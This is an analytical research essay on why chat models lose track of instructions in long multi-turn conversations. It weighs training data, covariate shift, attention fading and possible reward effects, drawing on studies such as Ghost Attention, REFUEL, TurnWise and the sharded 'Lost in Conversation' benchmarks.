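The preference labels are a more plausible cause than a short context window, which is unlikely because Meta's reward models received the earlier turns along with the reply. Meta's own preference dialogues averaged 3.9 turns, and the public datasets it added averaged between 1 and 3, so few comparisons could have depended on an instruction from ten turns back. The imitation data may also have lacked such cases, since each example consisted of a prompt and an answer.

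Meta's remedy, Ghost Attention, turns existing conversations into examples of an instruction being kept. Take a four-turn conversation about travel and the instruction "Act as Napoleon". A program adds the instruction to every user message, and the latest chat model writes the final reply. With a reminder in the message it is answering, the model replies as Napoleon. The program then removes the instruction from every message except the first and trains the model to write the same reply without the reminders. If $c$ is the instruction, and $u_i$ and $a_i$ are the user's and assistant's messages, the training loss is

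$$-\sum_k \log \pi_\theta\big(a_{n,k} \mid c + u_1,\, a_1,\, u_2,\, a_2,\, \dots,\, u_n,\, a_{n,<k}\big)$$

where $k$ runs over the tokens of the final reply only. The assistant's earlier messages stay in the input but add nothing to the loss, because they may not match the instruction. If $a_2$ were ordinary travel advice, training on it would teach the model to stop being Napoleon at the second turn. The model may even benefit from having such messages in its input, since it practises returning to the instruction after replies that ignored it.

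The team assembled the instructions at random from hobbies, languages and public figures, and shortened half of them. They tested the model by giving it a hobby or persona in the first message and later asking about it directly, with questions such as "What is your name?". Human evaluators checked the answers.

| Turn | Without Ghost Attention | With Ghost Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
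| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

All the conversations fit within the model's context window, so the model without Ghost Attention still had the instruction in its input when it failed. The paper doesn't report how many conversations these percentages are based on.

The perfect scores are also for an easy task, since naming a hobby on request doesn't show that the model stays in character. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that Llama-2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Presumably that model had already been trained with Ghost Attention, which Meta applied after the third of five rounds of RLHF.

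*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) uses a similar design. A frozen copy of the model receives the whole task in one message, and training moves the policy's final answer after a long conversation closer to what the copy would write. As in Ghost Attention, the earlier replies don't count toward the loss. The user keeps an earlier decision in some of the conversations and changes it in others. Meta's team had suggested extending Ghost Attention to instructions that change partway through.

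### What the new data leaves unexplained

After training with Ghost Attention, the network could recall an opening instruction for twenty turns, so the forgetting in Meta's test wasn't a fixed limit of the architecture. The model improved without a better reward, but the original reward may still have contributed to the forgetting.

The model may have forgotten earlier turns because it had little multi-turn training data, and RLHF may not have corrected this because forgetting didn't lower the reward.

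A reward that penalised forgetting might have helped at turn 4, where the model still succeeded 10% of the time. By turn 6, it never succeeded in Meta's test. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that the policy sometimes writes, so new data may have been the only practical remedy at turn 6.

The result doesn't exclude exploitation either. Suppose Ghost Attention cut forgetting to 0.1% of replies, and a faulty reward then multiplied the odds of forgetting by $e^2$, as in the recipe example. Forgetting would rise to only 0.7%, which a small human test could easily miss. Measurements before RLHF and after each round would have shown whether the reward made forgetting more common. But the published table has only one column with Ghost Attention and one without, and doesn't identify the RLHF round.

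### Learning from other people's conversations

Even with plenty of long conversations in its training data, a policy may do badly when it has to continue its own. Let $\ell(h)$ be its average error after a history $h$. Training lowers the first of these averages, but users experience the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim D}\big[\ell(h)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_\pi}\big[\ell(h)\big]$$

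$D$ is the distribution of histories in the training set, and $d_\pi$ is the distribution that arises when the policy $\pi$ talks to users. Covariate shift is the mismatch between the two. The policy's average error can be tiny over $D$ but large over $d_\pi$ if it makes most of its mistakes after histories that the training set lacks.

The mismatch can grow as a conversation continues. Suppose a policy gets 1% of replies wrong while its history resembles the training data, but its first mistake makes the history so unfamiliar that the policy gets every later reply wrong. It would average 0.15 mistakes in five turns and 1.97 in twenty, about thirteen times as many. A policy that recovered after each mistake would average 0.05 and 0.20.

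In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues showed that the errors of a policy trained on fixed examples can grow with the square of the number of steps. If an expert corrects the policy in situations it reaches by itself, the errors need only grow in proportion to the number of steps. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) extends this analysis to multi-turn dialogue.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured the mismatch in software agents by converting the history at each step into a list of numbers and comparing a student model's histories with those of the expert it had learned to imitate. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. The growing distance shows that imitation training doesn't remove covariate shift, but it doesn't by itself show that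 the student's actions got worse.

### The same reward with different histories

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, designed a training method called REFUEL to deal with covariate shift. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talks to a simulated user, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for up to five turns. The program picks a turn at random, has the policy write two alternative replies there, $y$ and $y'$, and continues the conversation from each. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, then scores both complete conversations, $\tau$ and $\tau'$. If $\pi_k$ is the current policy, the next one minimises the average of

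$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_k(y \mid h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid h)}{\pi_k(y' \mid h)}\right] - \big[r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big]\right)^2$$

The policy should change its preference between the two replies in proportion to the difference between the conversations' scores. In the second of two rounds of training, the team set $\eta$ to 10. With that setting, if the conversation with $y$ scores 0.05 higher than the one with $y'$, the odds of writing $y$ instead of $y'$ should rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65. Because the two conversations share a history, the difference in their scores is, on average, the difference in the long-term value of the two replies. REFUEL therefore doesn't need a second network to estimate that value, whereas the method of Shani and colleagues does.

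Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with baselines that differed in where their conversation histories came from and which replies they trained. The histories were either recorded dialogues from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, or conversations between the policy and the simulated user. Some baselines trained only the last reply, while others trained a reply at any turn and counted its effect on the rest of the conversation. The team built these baselines on three existing algorithms, and the table shows those that use REBEL, which has the same update rule as REFUEL. In all four rows, the policy wrote both replies being compared.

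| Histories used in training | Reply trained | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| Policy's own | Last | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| Recorded | Any | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| Policy's own (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

These are win rates against the untrained model in 500 test conversations judged by GPT-4, so 50% means no improvement. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

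When training covered only the last reply, the policy trained on recorded histories started well but had lost its advantage by turn 4. The policy trained on its own histories still had an advantage at turn 5, when it was 9.4 points ahead of the other policy. With the other two algorithms, DPO and RLOO, the gap was 3.6 points in the same direction. With RLOO, training on recorded histories made the policy clearly worse than the untrained model at turn 5, with a win rate of 42.6%.

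The reward can't easily explain these gaps. The policies with recorded histories did worse at later turns even though ArmoRM scored the whole conversation in every version. ArmoRM may have made little use of the early turns, but every run used the same reward model.

### How well the comparison isolates the histories

REFUEL's baselines keep the starting model, the algorithm and the reward fixed, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons available for conversations. But the lengths of the conversations changed along with the source of the histories. More than half of the recorded dialogues had one turn, and only 3.2% had five. The program chose the lengths of the policy's own conversations evenly, so about 20% had five turns. In a training set of 64,100 examples, that is roughly 12,800 five-turn conversations instead of 2,050.

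The results could therefore come from practice with longer conversations, regardless of who wrote them. The first-turn results support this explanation, because the policies trained on recorded histories did better there, as one would expect if they had seen many more one-turn conversations. The own-history policies also practised with the same simulated user used in the test. Both differences concern the training data, so the comparison still supports the broad claim that the data matter, but it is weaker evidence for covariate shift in particular.

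A second experiment by Gao and colleagues removes some of these differences. It used a different reward model and took the users' questions from existing dialogues, which fixed the number of turns. It compared conversation histories containing the policy's own replies with histories containing the recorded replies. When the policy was trained with REBEL on only the last reply, using its own replies in the history raised the overall win rate from 70.4% to 73.4% on UltraInteract and from 79.6% to 80.2% on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The gains with RLOO were about the same size.

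These gains are much smaller than the 9.4 points at turn 5, which suggests that conversation length or the simulated user contributed to the earlier gap. But a large effect in long conversations could have gone unnoticed in the second experiment, because only 0.3% of the UltraInteract dialogues and 2.2% of Anthropic's had five turns, and the paper doesn't give win rates by turn for this test.

The UltraInteract results also show that a large drop in quality under a new training method can be a training failure rather than exploitation. When REBEL trained replies at any turn, using recorded histories, the policy won only 34.4% of comparisons with the untrained model. Its reward score was also far below those of the other REBEL policies, so it hadn't gained a higher reward at the expense of quality.

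Neither experiment counted forgotten instructions or contradictions, but the paper does give examples of repetition, in which the baselines tend to solve a problem from scratch at every turn while REFUEL builds on its earlier work. If a count confirmed this difference, it would show that changing the training method can reduce repetition without changing the reward model. However, building on earlier work can also preserve mistakes. In one of the paper's conversations, REFUEL's first reply converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm instead of 777 cm, and a policy that never rechecks its calculations would use the wrong figure in later turns.

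### Adding conversations to the training data

More recent work has tried a simpler remedy, adding multi-turn examples. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) extended single prompts into conversations of up to eight turns by generating related or reworded requests and placing them before the original prompt. They then used these conversations to train Olmo 3 7B, a chat model with public training data.

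The test compares the model's answer to a question at the end of a conversation with its answer to the same question asked alone, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. A win rate below 50% for the end-of-conversation answers means that the earlier conversation made them worse.

To check whether the additional turns mattered, Graf and colleagues also trained on the new conversations cut down to one turn. These are the results for 10,000 added conversations, some of which came from a second method in which models talk to themselves.

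| Training stage and added data | Win rate against own single-turn answers | Win rate against GPT-4's single-turn answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, nothing added | 30.1% | 10.0% |
| Imitation, conversations cut to one turn | 40.2% | 16.9% |
| Imitation, up to eight turns | 41.9% | 20.7% |
| Preference training, nothing added | 35.0% | 37.4% |
| Preference training, conversations cut to one turn | 38.9% | 38.6% |
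| Preference training, up to eight turns | 40.9% | 38.7% |

Graf and colleagues conclude that multi-turn training data is vital for strong multi-turn performance, but this seems too strong given their own ablation. In all four comparisons, the one-turn version produced roughly two-thirds or more of the gain, so most of the benefit came from adding more chat data of this kind. The remaining differences are small, and the team ran each evaluation only once.

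In the version with up to eight turns, the added imitation data also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions in a single turn, from 81.3 to 72.8. Adding the same conversations to preference training caused no such drop.

The row for preference training with nothing added shows the effect of DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The pairs contained only single-turn conversations, yet the model's win rate against its own single-turn answers rose from 30.1% to 35.0%. Training on single-turn preferences evidently doesn't have to make later answers worse, even if it leaves them well below the standard of the model's single-turn answers.

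Each request in this test makes sense by itself, so a model could ignore the whole history and still answer well. The test can't show whether a model keeps following an early instruction. It also doesn't test covariate shift, because GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies.

*When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) gives evidence from questions about images and other media, in tests where the model had to continue its own conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni on 1,018 short conversation examples raised accuracy on open multi-turn questions by 3.42 percentage points without reducing single-turn accuracy. Accuracy on long conversations rose by 4.36 points, although the training examples were all short. Fine-tuning corrected 261 answers but introduced 90 new errors. The improvement came from imitation alone, so it didn't require a better reward, but the experiment covered only one model and one random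 seed.

Researchers could use REFUEL's public code to run the direct test described in the first section, giving ArmoRM every turn in one run and only the last two in the other. Each round of REFUEL's training took two hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They would also need a benchmark that sets a constraint early and checks whether the model follows it throughout the conversation, such as *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), in which accuracy on even a single constraint falls by more than 11% as conversations lengthen.

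## Forgetting in long conversations as a limit of the models

Models could lose track of conversations regardless of the reward they trained on. The problem can't simply be that models are unable to remember an early instruction, since Llama 2 could recall an opening instruction for twenty turns after training with Ghost Attention. But chat models often have to combine several instructions that arrive one at a time, which is harder, and even strong models do it badly.

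### The same task in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) splits each of 600 instructions into pieces called shards. In one original instruction, the user asks how long a boy needs to make sixty snowballs if he makes twenty an hour and two melt every fifteen minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long he will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rates and the target in later messages. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, choosing which shard to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or the user runs out of shards, so the model can make several attempts.

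The team tested fifteen models on six kinds of task, with ten runs for each instruction and setting. As a control, they also put all the shards into a single message as a list. If splitting the instruction had lost information, scores would have fallen there too. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Task | Original instruction | Shards in one message | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
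| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models and tasks, the single-message list kept 95.1% of the original score. Revealing one shard per turn reduced the score by an average of 39%, according to the paper's abstract and results. A figure caption gives 35%, but the ratios in the results table support the higher figure.

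Length can't explain most of this loss. Only the summary task involves long documents, and in a smaller experiment GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already showed the loss when the instruction came in two pieces. Splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. *Drift No More?* (2025) also found that models' drift from their goals levelled off, and that reminders reduced it.

Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to unreliability. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%.

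The split between aptitude and unreliability is less informative than it seems, because four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. On those tasks, a model that solves a problem in two to eight of its ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If its success rate falls from ten in ten to three in ten, its aptitude stays at 100. But the small fall in aptitude shows that the models could still complete most of the tasks in some runs, so they could usually still access the information.

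### Results for models of 2026

Newer models still do worse when an instruction is split across turns. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the test on the four tasks with right and wrong answers, revealing the shards in a logical order. GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1% with the full instruction and 48.5% with the shards. (The paper prints 92.7% for the full instruction, which doesn't match its four task scores.) DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

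*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used all six tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. The two newest models lost the least. However, GPT-4o lost 28.4 points in the 2025 experiment by Laban and colleagues, so some of the newest models' apparent improvement over the 2025 results must come from differences between the two set-ups.

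*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss when models could look up documents. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma when given the full question, but the two scored about the same when given the question in pieces.

In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 for the first answer to 59.0 for the second, and GPT-4o's dropped from 58.2 to 50.2. This is weaker evidence of a conversational limit, since a patient's follow-up question may be harder than the first.

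GPT-5.2 did much better in the test by Graf and colleagues, where each question makes sense without the earlier conversation. Its answers at the end of a conversation won 47.6% of comparisons with its answers to the same questions asked alone. The figure was 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B and 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat. GPT-5.2 loses nearly half its score when it has to assemble a task from several messages, but very little when it only has to answer a new question after a conversation, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining the messages.

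### The model's own earlier answers

Laban and colleagues identify several behaviors behind the failures. Models propose full solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers. The behavior closest to forgetting is that they give too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to the middle ones.

Restating the user's instructions at the end of a conversation recovered only about half of the loss from spreading them over several messages, so forgetting doesn't explain all of it. Adding a final message that restated every shard of the instructions raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when it received the same shards in a single message with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini rose from 50.4% to 66.5%, compared with 84.4% for the single message. In the remaining failures, the model had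 every requirement in the latest message, so something in the earlier conversation must have hurt its performance.

The September study tested whether the loss came from the model's own earlier replies. Li, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. The average score over 2,973 conversations rose from 55.0% to 57.7%, a gain of only about a seventh of the average loss. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22.3 points for calls to software tools but fell by 13.3 for code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful. DeepSeek's average score fell by 14.9 points.

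Shortening the conversation didn't cause the improvement. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing each reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 6.9 points, and repeating the word to match the original reply's length raised them by 6.8.

The team then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the outcome. For tasks with right and wrong answers, at least one replacement led to a correct answer in 48.4% of the failed conversations.

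These percentages probably overstate the influence of single replies. The team selected conversations that had gone badly and made about six replacements in each. If replaying a failed conversation unchanged gave a correct answer 10% of the time, six replays would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations. The models' answers did vary between runs. When the researchers repeated sixty of the strongest replacements twice more, only 71.7% had the same kind of effect all three times. Replaying each conversation unedited would show how many of the successes were due to chance.

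### A mismatch of intent

Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what the user means and what the model understands. They argue that when a user gives partial instructions, the model guesses the rest based on what an average user would want, and that larger models would only get better at guessing for the average user.

Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and writes a complete request, which the assistant then answers. A further model gives the mediator general rules, which it derives from pairs of failed conversations and successful single-message versions. These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini:

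| What the assistant works from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conversation in pieces | 53.6% |
| With a summary | 54.7% |
| With Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts | 56.5% |
| The mediator's request | 73.9% |
| Original full instruction | 86.9% |

The mediator also raised GPT-5.2's score by 24.1 points and DeepSeek's by 21.1. Liu and colleagues conclude from the poor results with Mem0 that remembering facts isn't enough, and that the assistant needs help understanding the user's intent.

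The experiment doesn't establish that explanation, because the mediator also changes what the assistant receives. It gathers the requirements into one message and removes the assistant's earlier answers. Under one of its published rules, it must collect every number and detail from the user's messages and ignore the AI's responses. These changes should help whether or not the model had misunderstood the user.

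The theoretical argument has a similar weakness. It assumes that the conversation lacks the information needed to identify what the user wants, which is true in the early turns, but by the end of these tests the user has normally revealed every shard. The mediator could write a much better request from the same conversation, so most of the information must have been there. Liu and colleagues also report a nearly constant loss of about 60% across the models in the 2025 study, but that figure appears to be the share of the score that the models kept.

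### Fading attention to the opening

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all chat models, computes each new token by taking a weighted average of information from earlier ones. The weights, called attention, add up to one. If attention were spread evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens would receive a share of

$$\frac{P}{P+t}$$

after $t$ further tokens. A thirty-token prompt would have 23% of the attention after 100 tokens and 3% after 1,000, even though nothing had removed it from the input.

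*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* tested for this effect by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different opening instructions. As the conversation continued, the chatbot under test followed its own instruction less and began to follow its partner's. In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the opening instruction stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply between turns. If attention had been diluted evenly as the conversation grew, the share would have declined smoothly. The paper acknowledges that it did not prove a causal link between the fading attention and the drift, although strengthening attention to the instruction did reduce the drift.

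Both Llama models belong to a family that Meta trained for chat, but the fading also occurs in models with no preference training. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, used Pythia, a set of research models that had learned only to continue text. He gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and measured the difference between the network's internal states. Any remaining difference had to come from the prompt. It shrank roughly as

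$$\delta(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the trace of the prompt is about a quarter as strong after 1,000 tokens as after 100. In the smallest Pythia model tested, the faster fading began within roughly the first billion tokens of training.

Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the difference eventually shrinks at least as fast as $P(\log t)^{L-1}/t$ up to a constant factor, where $L$ is the number of layers. He notes that for trained networks the bound is too loose to be informative at the lengths he measured, so the evidence for fading in those models comes from the experiments.

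Some fading therefore clearly occurs before any training on a preference reward. But a faint trace of the prompt doesn't necessarily cause forgetting. The passages came from Wikipedia and gave the model no reason to look back at the prompt, whereas a user's question can direct attention to an early instruction. Xiang found that increasing attention to the prompt made models follow instructions better but also made them echo the instructions. A model may therefore restate what the user said for reasons unrelated to a reward.

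### Training with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can reduce the loss in performance when a program checks the answers. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen chat models on mathematics and coding problems split into up to five pieces. The policy continued conversations that included its own earlier replies, and it earned 1 point if its final answer was correct. In a tenth of the conversations, the program withheld some of the pieces and gave the point for writing "Abstain" instead of guessing.

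Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score with the pieces from 50.6% to 60.6%, while its score with the single-message list stayed at about 81%, so the gap shrank by roughly a third. The score for database queries, which weren't in the training data, rose from 46.1% to 63.2%. The limit is evidently not fixed by the network's size or design.

Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely raised the model's average retention (the share of its score it keeps when the task comes in pieces), from 62.6% to 62.7%. This is a weak test of imitation, because Gemini's own retention was only 56.6%.

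The most useful comparison for the question of rewards varied how many training conversations were incomplete. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Share of incomplete conversations in training | Score with pieces, as a share of the single-message score | Recognised that it lacked information |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
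| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers helped, but it made the model slightly less likely to notice missing information. This makes sense because the model often couldn't tell whether the user's latest message was the last, and a guess could earn a point but saying it needed more information never would. Adding some incomplete conversations made waiting worthwhile, but adding too many taught the model to abstain even when it could have solved the problem.

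Here the reward plausibly did encourage answering too soon, because it never covered a conversation where waiting was right. Basing the reward on more of the history wouldn't have corrected this. But the drop from 23.0% to 17.4% is small, and the incomplete conversations changed the training data as well as the reward.

*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) also used checkable answers, but trained the model to keep a short written memory and rewrite it at every turn. This recovered up to 60 points of the loss on grade-school mathematics and worked better than training on the full history. Without further training, the model also improved on harder mathematics and on a long-document test.

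These remedies don't show what caused the original failure. Part of the improvement could come from practice on the model's own conversations, as with REFUEL, and a model may learn to overcome a weakness whether it came from its architecture, its data or an earlier reward.

### Before and after preference training

Nearly all the chat models in these experiments had already been through preference training, so their failures don't rule out the reward as a cause. If human or AI judges usually preferred a complete answer to a clarifying question, training would have taught all of these models to answer too soon. The failure would then appear in every model and look like a limit of the technology. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, attributing early guesses to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies, but they didn't test it. The fault would lie in which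 replies the reward favoured or how much of the later conversation it accounted for, so even a reward model that read every earlier message perfectly could have it.

Only a comparison of the same model before and after preference training can show whether that training worsened the loss of quality in long conversations. A short search found one such comparison, in the Olmo 3 experiments by Graf and colleagues. Before preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model had learned only to continue text and imitate example replies. It beat GPT-4's answers 23.9% of the time when given the question alone, but only 10.0% of the time when the question came at the end of a conversation. After training on single-turn preferences, the figures were 42.8% and 37.4%, so the gap shrank from 13.9 points to 5.4.

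The gap therefore existed before preference training, and the training reduced it. The model's results improved much less when compared with its own single-turn answers, so how much the training helped depends on the measure.

However, the comparison provides little evidence about exploitation. The test doesn't check whether preference training made the model worse at keeping an early instruction, which could have happened even if its answers improved in general. The model was also trained with DPO, which uses no reward model that could miss parts of the conversation.

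Researchers could run the sharded test on Olmo 3 at each stage of its training, since its developers publish the intermediate models. They would count early guesses and broken instructions as well as correct answers. A model that has learned only to continue text would need a few example conversations in its prompt. If early guesses were just as common before preference training as afterwards, the habit would come from earlier training. If they became much more common during preference training, the preferences would be the likely cause, and researchers could then vary how much of the conversation the judges read.
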